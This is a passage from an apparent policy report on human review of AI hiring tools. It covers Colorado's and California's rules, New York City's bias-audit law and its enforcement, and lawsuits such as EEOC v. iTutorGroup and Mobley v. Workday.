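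The assessor can also give the samples and notes to a second manager, without the scores, and ask whom they would hire. If the second manager prefers someone else, that doesn't prove the first followed the score, because interviewers often disagree. But if second managers prefer someone else across many vacancies, and the first managers' choices keep matching the top score, the employer's account becomes hard to believe.

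The example covers only the candidates the manager interviewed. If the same tool picked those five from 400 applicants, the interviews are no evidence of why the other 395 were not interviewed. Under the act, narrowing the options is a way to affect an outcome, so the employer needs separate evidence for the earlier stage.

That evidence will usually be harder to find. Leila's reviewer, who rejected 360 people by rank, was in much the same position as the manager who took the top name. Northmere has 8,760 scored rejections, and for 70% of them it has no record that anyone opened the application. If the act applied to Northmere, the company would do best to treat all 8,760 as covered.

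### What a rejected applicant can ask for

An employer must tell applicants about a covered tool before using it, and a prominent public notice near the application form is enough. Several deadlines apply after a rejection that the tool materially influenced.

| What happens | What the employer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The employer rejects the applicant | Explain the decision, the tool's role and the applicant's rights in plain language | 30 days |
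| The applicant asks for more information | Provide it | 15 days |
| The applicant asks for a human review | Confirm the request | 10 days |
| | Finish the review | 45 days |

An applicant who asks for a review on the day the explanation arrives could wait 75 days from rejection to result, and by then the employer may have filled the post. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would have suspended the rejection during the review "where possible". But suspending the rejection does little to help the applicant if the employer keeps interviewing other applicants.

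The explanation has to come from the log. Applicants can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. Under the October draft, they could also get their score or rank. Crenshaw objects that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. Under the August draft, an employer fails to comply if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons for a rejection. Northmere couldn't do this for many applicants, because its log contains false reasons and overwritten settings.

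Applicants can correct wrong facts but not scores or opinions. If the software lost half of a CV, the applicant could have the missing job added, and under the August draft the employer would have to repeat the decision with the corrected data. An applicant who thinks a score of 63 is unfair has to ask for a human review.

The act defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, who also:

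- considers relevant, available primary evidence
- has training in conducting the review
- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations and types of input, and the main factors behind it

To meet the first condition, the employer needs to have kept the CV. The third condition is a legal ban on rubber-stamping. It concerns what reviewers do, so an employer can't prove compliance with a training certificate. Seeded cases are a better test.

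The August draft added that, where feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. It also required employers to protect reviewers from retaliation and from steering by upper management. An employer would have difficulty meeting that second requirement if its head of recruitment made a reviewer justify her overrides in front of her team, as happened at Northmere.

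Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review, but it isn't clear how far this goes. The August draft applied the ban to automated decision-making technology, which under the act doesn't include tools that only summarise or translate. On that wording, a reviewer could use software to translate a foreign diploma but not to suggest whether the rejection was right. A summary can leave out experience that the first tool ignored, so an assessor should check that the reviewer opened the original CV.

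One example in the August draft sets a low standard for review. When software refuses a shopper a store credit card, the reviewer only has to check that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold. This makes sense for a fixed threshold, but a fit score can undervalue an applicant even when the software works as designed, so this kind of review would miss many of the mistakes that matter in hiring.

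### When a review is "commercially reasonable"

The act requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and doesn't define the phrase. Under the August draft, employers had to weigh seven factors, including the harm to the applicant, whether the outcome is reversible, the employer's size and the marginal cost of the review. An employer also had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed that review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and gave housing as its example. A single job rejection might not qualify.

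If a review takes 20 minutes and the reviewer costs $45 an hour, each review costs $15. The draft's factor is marginal cost, so the relevant figure is $15 for each applicant who actually asks, which a large employer would struggle to call unreasonable. An employer refusing reviews might want to cite the total cost instead, which would be about $131,000 for 2,920 hours of work if all 8,760 people rejected after scoring at Northmere asked for one.

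### The records an assessor would ask for

Colorado's act requires employers to keep records "reasonably necessary" to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after each decision, compared with a minimum of six months under the EU AI Act. Colorado's act doesn't prescribe the fields of an activity log either, but it gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples of what the records may include. Vendors must also keep their own compliance records for three years.

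A vendor's default settings can delete an applicant's score before a review is finished. Northmere's vendor deletes log entries after 90 days. If Northmere sent its explanation on day 30 and the applicant asked for a review on day 50, the review could run until day 95, five days after the score was deleted.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's version identifiers and changelogs | Which version produced the score | Act |
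| The public notice and the dates it was online | Whether applicants were told beforehand | Act |
| The output, and when the person deciding saw it | Whether the presumption applies | Adopted rules |
| CVs, work samples and dated interview notes, with opening times | Independent review of other information | Adopted rules |
| Schedules and the number of applications per reviewer | Enough time | Adopted rules |
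| Written permissions, and overrides that took effect | Authority | Adopted rules |
| Reviewers' experience and training for the job they are filling | Expertise | Adopted rules |
| Rejections that went against every output the person saw | Decisions inconsistent with the tool | Adopted rules |
| Each explanation sent and each request received, with dates | Whether the employer met the deadlines | Act and adopted rules |
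| For each human review: the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times, the evidence available, the result and written reasons | Whether the review was meaningful | August draft |
| The costs and staffing behind any refusal to review | Whether a review was commercially unreasonable | August draft |

The August draft called for a record of the evidence "available to the reviewer", which may be much more than the reviewer read. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October, proposed recording what reviewers considered. An assessor should ask for that record too, even if the final rules don't require it.

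Employers that use a covered tool must keep records. This includes an employer that is confident of rebutting the presumption every time, because without records it would have no evidence for the rebuttal.

### How California differs

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. They cover technology used to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, in the words Mondaq quotes. In Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, this means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must:

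1. know how to interpret and use the output
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
3. have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

California's rule is closer to the UK test, which also depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved. The two managers in Colorado's example would probably get the same results in California, since only the one who interviews candidates, instead of taking the top name, is involved in the decision.

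Colorado's and California's rules lead to different results when a person reviews everything properly but gives the automated score real weight. The August draft describes an employer that gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. In Colorado the tool is covered, because half of the assessment is more than negligible. In California it would probably fall outside the regulations, because people analysed the other information and could change the result. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's.

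California's regulations apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's act has no such thresholds and also covers nonprofits.

A covered business in California must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. The business need not offer either option in hiring if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant in California may therefore have no right to human review where one in Colorado would. To check whether the exception applies, an assessor needs evidence about the tool, such as accuracy and bias tests, and cannot rely on records of a reviewer's work instead.

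California also has civil rights regulations on automated hiring, in effect since 1 October 2025. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making", so an employer can't avoid them by involving a person. Sources usually say the rules require employers to keep hiring data for four years. An assessor should check the regulation to confirm which records must be kept before approving a deletion schedule. An employer hiring in both states may find it simplest to use the longer period for everyone, but a breach could then expose more applicant data.

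### Objections from business and from advocates

The Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to the October draft, in which the presumption depended partly on whether the decision matched the tool's output. Crenshaw argues that this "conflates correlation with causation". If a tool is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who always decides correctly will agree with it 95% of the time without ever looking at its output.

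This is a good argument against using agreement as evidence of influence. But the adopted rule seems to have dropped that condition without replacing it, so it presumes influence in more cases than the draft did. In experiments, a tool's bias shifted people's choices, even among professionals who mostly ignored its advice, which gives the broader rule some support. Influence is therefore a reasonable starting assumption, though the experiments can't establish it for any particular decision.

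The Chamber also fears that the presumption removes the incentive to review applications. Employers can still rebut the presumption with a documented review, so some incentive remains. But in high-volume screening, documenting a real review of every applicant may cost more than sending explanations, so some employers will probably accept coverage and review only the applicants who ask.

Business groups from technology, banking and other industries also complained about the short time for compliance at the hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted at least 12 months after the final rules. The department replied in a cover letter to the October draft that the Attorney General would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while businesses came into compliance. Crenshaw points out that this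 doesn't bind future enforcement and that the department didn't define such violations.

In July, EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, and two other organisations asked the department to close loopholes in the act. At the October hearing, EPIC called the draft rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of them would let employers and other users of these tools keep avoiding responsibility. The adopted rules partly address this concern by taking into account whether the person deciding had enough time. They couldn't remove the "commercially reasonable" limit on human review because it is in the act.

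### Enforcement and discrimination claims

Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and applicants can't sue under it. If the Attorney General thinks a violation can be cured, the employer gets a notice and 60 days to fix it. The Attorney General can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provisions expire on 1 January 2030. An employer can cure a late explanation by sending it, but it can't recover a deleted log or show that someone read an application when nobody did.

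For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. With so few resources, the department will probably examine very few employers.

Enforcement is also on hold. According to the compliance company KPA, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and a federal court blocked the law's enforcement on 27 April. KPA believes the new act supersedes the lawsuit's immediate practical effect. But Mills (2026) reported in October, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that enforcement was still suspended, and Staney wrote in December that it would stay suspended until two weeks after the judge rules. The act still applies to decisions made from 1 January. An employer that waits for the ruling before keeping records could have two weeks to start and no evidence for its earlier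 decisions.

The presumption settles whether the act covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. Applicants can sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and complying with the new act is no defence.

In those cases, fault is divided between vendor and employer, and the vendor is liable only to the extent that its tool materially influenced the decision. Proof that the score hardly affected the decision could keep an employer outside the new act, but the vendor could also use it to argue that the employer alone was at fault.

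## New York City: a required audit that leaves logs and oversight untested

New York City regulated hiring software before Colorado and California did, and it chose a different safeguard, the bias audit. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) describe the law as the world's first to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

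### What the law requires

Under the New York City Administrative Code, a system is an "automated employment decision tool" if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's 2023 rule, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, a fit score is a simplified output but a transcript of a video interview is not.

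The auditor compares outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves forward, and the impact ratio is:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 216 of 800 women, the selection rates are 30% and 27%, so the women's impact ratio is 27 ÷ 30, or 0.9. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone suing it for discrimination could use that figure as evidence.

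For tools that score applicants, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. The employer may use the scores very differently. Of the 400 applicants for Leila's post, about 200 scored above the median, but only 40 could get an interview. A group could be well represented in the top 200 and almost absent from the top 40, and the ratio wouldn't show it.

The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website and notify applicants that it will use the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. DLA Piper calls this a right to opt out, but the city's rule doesn't require employers to provide an alternative process. Penalties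 can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

### What the auditor doesn't have to check

An auditor can calculate every required ratio from a spreadsheet of applicants, groups and outcomes, but the calculation doesn't show whether the spreadsheet is complete. A bias auditor has no duty to check it against other records, the way Northmere's assessor checked the log. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the New York law as a case study, notes that the law doesn't stop anyone from leaving out particular periods of historical data, as long as they disclose the choice. Under the rule, the auditor also largely decides how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

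Missing information about race can also change the result. Suppose 100 of 200 White applicants advanced, as did 45 of the 100 applicants who identified themselves as Black. The rates are 50% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 0.9. If another 100 Black applicants left the question blank and 30 of them advanced, the true rate for Black applicants is 37.5%. If the rate for White applicants is still 50%, the ratio falls to 0.75.

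The rule also leaves open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision. Suppose a tool recommends 100 of 400 men and 100 of 400 women, and managers then interview 60 of the recommended men and 30 of the recommended women. The impact ratio is 1 for the tool but 0.5 for the interviews. An auditor who looks only at the tool would miss the disparity the managers introduced, and would also miss any correction managers made to a biased tool.

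Even an audit of the whole decision would reveal little about human oversight, because impact ratios compare outcomes between groups without measuring whether decisions were correct. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to have ratios close to 1. Northmere wrongly rejected about 350 people, and if those mistakes were spread evenly across groups, its ratios could still be close to 1. The auditor also wouldn't have to check whether reviewers can reverse a rejection or whether they open the applications.

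### How an employer can decide that the law doesn't apply

The Council's text doesn't define "substantially assist", so DCWP did so in its rule. A tool is covered only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including human judgement

An employer that gives 40 points to a fit score, 40 to an interview and 20 to a skills test is therefore outside the law, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. So is an employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside the CV and give the CV more weight. The difficulty is that the employer decides for itself whether this describes its recruiters, and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. (Colorado's presumption puts the burden the other way round.)

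If Northmere hired in New York, its managers might sincerely say that reviewers give the CV the most weight. But its log has no record of anyone opening 70% of the applications rejected after scoring. The software's score or ranking was probably the only basis for rejecting most of those applicants, which would bring the tool within the law. Someone would have to test the human oversight to know whether the law applies, but the law doesn't require this.

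Compliance is almost impossible to measure from outside. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%). Some of the other employers may have been breaking the law, but others may have used no automated hiring tool, or used one and decided it was out of scope. The researchers call this "null compliance" because a missing report doesn't establish a violation.

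Other counts were similarly low. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black found five companies with public results in *NYC AI Audit Law*. A year later, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cited a crowd-sourced tracker that listed 25, two of which had since taken their reports down. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told the news service that many employers were avoiding the law by claiming some human involvement. She may well be right, but we can't tell from these counts how many employers did this.

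### The State Comptroller checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest account is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, sells bias audits. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and re-examined 32 companies whose published bias audits DCWP had already reviewed.

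DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, but the gap suggests that DCWP had not looked carefully. It hadn't used its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

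All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison couldn't include an employer that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply to it. Investigators need other leads to find such employers. The Comptroller's staff looked for leads in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which DCWP did not routinely do.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance blog, reports that the agency received two in two years. It also reports that only three of the Comptroller's 12 test calls reached the agency. Twelve calls is a small sample, but the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is still about 47%. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The city didn't record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so its complaint log was incomplete.

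Rejected applicants also have little reason to call, because they can see that an employer hasn't posted an audit but usually can't tell whether it used a covered tool. Even if the hotline had worked perfectly, a low number of complaints would therefore be weak evidence of compliance.

DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, proper tracking of complaints, more use of the technology office, and investigations that include interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified.

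The promised interviews and demonstrations could help with the question of scope. An investigator will learn more by asking a recruiter to work through a real list than by reading the company's website. DCWP would still need the log to see how recruiters work when no one is watching.

### A tool can look fair on average

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in how the audit examines bias. It analyses about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then classified each applicant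 as recommended or not recommended.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. That is an impact ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. The researchers then calculated the ratio for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

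Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) had adverse impact against them. Of the 883 with enough data on Asian applicants, 47 (5.3%) did. If the models had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most favoured group in each affected position, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

The figures below are invented, but they show how an average can hide this.

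| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Bana gives a similar example in Dunham's (2026) interview, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, and says it is roughly the pattern the team found. Dunham reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to an affected position. The paper puts that figure at 31%, and 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to affected positions.

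The study didn't test any audit published under Local Law 144, and its data end before enforcement began. It is relevant because the city's rule illustrates how to calculate ratios with data that a vendor has pooled from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues read the example as merging all the data, and they recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position instead. However, many positions attract too few applicants from some groups to give a reliable ratio.

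The results are also limited evidence of discrimination. Adverse impact can justify an investigation but doesn't by itself make a tool illegal. The researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, and tools that read CVs may give different results from games. About 62% of applicants didn't report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study, so the researchers probably missed some positions with adverse impact.

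The data also don't show what happened after each recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection, reasoning that nobody could read an average of 2,404 applications per position. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they don't know how hiring managers used the recommendations. Logs of the managers' later decisions would have shown this.

They also found a harm that no single employer's audit could detect. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would put that share at about 3% (0.418⁴). The actual share is higher because the vendor reuses an applicant's gameplay for 330 days and its models often weigh it in similar ways. In a few cases, different companies used the same model. An applicant rejected by four employers may not realize that, in effect,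 one vendor assessed her once.

### New leadership, same law

Employers' duties had not changed by late 2026, but DCWP had a new head. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over after the agency had responded to the Comptroller. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new research division. The agency's early priorities have included pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making. The firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools.

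In October The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) covered a City Council hearing on AI and reported that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. That strategy would help Local Law 144 most if DCWP stopped refusing to look for violations without a complaint. The Council has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees but doesn't change the bias audit.

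Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that draws on New York City's Local Law 144 but requires notices instead of bias audits. Employers there will still have some reason to test their tools, because courts may consider the tests in discrimination cases.

### The case for a narrow audit

A narrow audit is cheap. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to do the required calculations. The software needs reliable data, which they list among the remaining difficulties, but nobody has to spend weeks at the employer's office. The human oversight tests at Northmere took nearly 60 hours of reading, not counting the assessor's own work. A small employer might give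 up a useful tool rather than pay for that every year.

Impact ratios are also easier to compare across employers than catch rates. The formula for an impact ratio is the same at a bank and a supermarket, whereas a catch rate depends on how hard the assessor made the seeded cases. Comparisons of impact ratios are still less exact than the shared formula suggests, because one audit may use an employer's own records and another may use pooled or test data.

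The best argument for the law is that audits are published. Because the companies' audits were online, the Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations that DCWP had missed. Outsiders can't recheck the ICO's inquiry or a vendor's self-assessment under the EU AI Act in the same way. The law also gave auditors a real requirement to practise on, and Lam and colleagues applied their assurance framework to it.

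These are good reasons to keep the bias audit, but they don't justify treating it as evidence about logs or human oversight. New York could also have employers publish how many applications they received, how many the audit included, and what share of the rejected applications a person had opened, without losing much of the simplicity. A company that received 12,000 applications and published an audit of 9,000 would then have to explain why the other 3,000 were left out. Employers that use a scoring tool but consider it out of scope could publish a short statement explaining why. An employer could still inflate the share of applications opened by clicking through them without reading them, so DCWP would need to check some of the figures against the logs.

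## Disputed decisions: what applicants, workers and courts uncovered

Rejected applicants can rarely tell whether software scored them or whether anyone read their application. In a handful of disputes, the facts have emerged or are starting to. One applicant ran her own experiment, committees under an Australian official re-examined promotions, and others went to court. An assurance review could have established most of these facts earlier and with much less work than a lawsuit.

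### The applicant who applied twice

iTutorGroup taught English online to students in China and hired tutors in the United States who worked from home. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination, sued it in 2022. According to HRD's *iTutorGroup to pay $365,000 to settle EEOC discriminatory hiring suit*, the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The EEOC counted more than 200 people whom the software had rejected this way.

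According to Legal Dive, the agency alleged in its complaint that a woman applied with her real birth date and was rejected immediately. About a day later, she sent the same information except for a more recent birth date, and iTutorGroup offered her an interview. The company denied the allegations and settled in 2023, so no court ruled on them.

Her second application worked much like a seeded case. She changed one fact and got the opposite result, which made age the obvious explanation. One such pair is convincing evidence when a tool applies a fixed rule, but much weaker evidence when its scores vary, as Talenteria's did. If inconsistency alone favoured the younger version in one pair out of five, an assessor would need about five pairs that all favoured the younger version. The chance of that happening by accident would be roughly one in 3,000.

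The woman couldn't have learned from her experiment where the cut-off lay or how many other people it had affected. An assessor could find the cut-off with a few more invented applicants. If a 40-year-old passes and a 70-year-old doesn't, the assessor can halve the range each time and reach the exact age in five more applications. The assessor would have to do this separately for men and women, because under the alleged rule a woman of 57 failed and a man of 57 passed. To count the people affected, the assessor would need each applicant's birth date, sex and status.

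Asking for a list of every active rejection rule and reading it would be quicker still. Even someone who knows nothing about software should notice a rule that uses a birth date. But several of the checks described earlier could have missed it. New York's bias audit compares applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, not by age. A fixed age limit also probably falls outside both the EU AI Act and the ICO's definition of a decision, although discrimination law still applies to it.

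According to an archived EEOC press release (2025), the $365,000 settlement goes to applicants whom the software automatically rejected because of their age. There were more than 200 of them, so an equal split would give each person less than $1,825. Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* adds that the company agreed to invite applicants it had allegedly rejected for their age in March and April 2020 to reapply. By the time of the settlement, the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so the invitation had little value unless hiring resumed. The company also agreed to five years of EEOC monitoring, according to JD Supra.

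### A rejection at 1:50 in the morning

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday has become the main US test of whether a vendor can be liable for its hiring software. Mobley is African American, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, and that every employer turned him down. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

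Mobley says that he applied to one employer at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted that rejection emails sent at night, like this one, supported a plausible inference that software had made the decision. She didn't find that software had rejected him, because on a motion to dismiss a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they could amount to a valid claim.

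Several explanations would fit a 55-minute gap:

- The employer had written a knock-out rule that rejected Mobley at once, and the email went out after a preset delay.
- An AI tool gave him a low score, and the system rejected everyone with a low score.
- A recruiter working late, or in another time zone, saw the score and rejected him.
- A recruiter read his application and rejected him without using a score.

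An activity log could distinguish these four cases. In the first, it would show the name of a rule and his answer to a question. In the second, it would show a score followed by a status change from a system account, and in the last two, a named person's actions. The time of the email can't distinguish the cases because it shows only when the message went out. A record of when the recruiter opened the application would help with the last two, though it wouldn't show what persuaded the recruiter.

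The same distinction may affect who is liable. US law against job discrimination covers employers and their agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it part of their traditional role in hiring. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent because it takes no part in choosing whom to hire. iTutorGroup's alleged rule resembled the spreadsheet filter, whereas Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, recommend some candidates and reject others.

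At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer agreed that a claim of intentional discrimination would succeed only if the employer knew about the design. Lin concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he hadn't alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She let his disparate impact claims proceed. These concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it, so they depend heavily on data about who got which score.

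### Who counts as "not recommended"

In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025), Lin allowed Mobley's side to notify other people who might join the age claim. They had to be at least 40 and to have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 without getting an "employment recommendation". Under Lin's definition, applicants met that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and the software either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

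Workday argued that it doesn't make recommendations, so nobody could belong to the group. The judge pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". She wrote that a person with a "low" result could belong to the group, and left the parties to work out whether "good" was a recommendation.

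An assessor has the same problem when counting overrides. "Unable to score" is the hardest label to classify. If a recruiter reviews only the strong matches, an applicant with no score is no better off than one with a low score, as 40 people discovered at Northmere.

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period. This figure covers all rejections on the platform, including those at employers that had switched the AI features off, although people often quote it as a measure of AI rejections.

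The next dispute was over which employers had switched on the AI features. The plaintiffs wanted applicants to pick from a list of Workday's customers. Workday objected that this would be "unfairly prejudicial" to those customers, according to HR Dive. In a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) that August, Lin proposed a compromise. Applicants would name the employers they remembered, and an outside administrator would check the names against Workday's list of employers that had enabled AI features. The list wouldn't be "controlling", so the plaintiffs could challenge it. If it was incomplete, Workday would pay for a second check.

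A list like this shows which employers switched a feature on, but not whether the feature scored a particular applicant or whether a recruiter looked at the result. The feature may not have scored an applicant if, for example, the job closed before the employer switched it on. To establish all three facts, an employer needs dated records of its settings, a score for each application and a record of who viewed that score. Lin left it to the employers to answer whether the feature had scored an applicant, and put the burden of proving it on the plaintiffs.

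### Who has the scores

In May 2025, Lin thought Workday could probably supply the data. Workday stores the applications, can see which customers have enabled AI features, and can look up an applicant's skills-match score with a customer's consent. Its contracts bar it from reading applicants' confidential data except under a court order.

On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her reasoning in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and control means a legal right to obtain the data on demand. The exception for court orders didn't give Workday that right. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the contract, under which the customer owns "all right, title and interest" in its content.

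The plaintiffs had also sent legal demands to other companies, some of which told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate, but in the meantime an applicant could ask both the company that stored her score and the company that owned it without getting it from either.

The plaintiffs' lawyers share the blame. Workday gave them a customer list on 7 October 2025, and by mid-January they hadn't sent a demand to any of them. In *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that the evidence suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months.

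Employers may also have deleted some of the evidence. California's four years is the longest retention period in the laws covered in earlier sections. An employer that kept records only that long would have deleted a September 2020 application by September 2024, eight months before Lin allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants. Companies have to preserve evidence for lawsuits they expect to face, but hundreds of Workday's customers aren't parties to this one and may have had no reason to keep their records longer.

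An assessor can find this problem in an afternoon by picking one rejected applicant from each year, asking the employer for each person's score, and recording how long the scores take to arrive and who had to approve their release. If the employer and vendor each refer her to the other, their contract needs changing.

Beeler also ruled that Workday could keep its bias-test data confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in an "AI Fact Sheet", but she held that mentioning them outside the lawsuit didn't waive the protection. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction for this reason. That is sensible for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it means that an employer choosing software may read that a vendor tests for bias and have no way to learn what the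 tests found. A board that wants an assurance report it can show to applicants or regulators should settle that with its lawyers before the work starts, since they may prefer to keep the report confidential.

### Where the Workday case stands in December 2026

The claims have survived so far. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of rulings, Lin let the claims under California law continue in June 2026. In July she denied Workday an early appeal on whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that by September the plaintiffs were asking to proceed as a class action.

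Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the class action, and the other asks Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine every job separately. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to use them and how to configure them.

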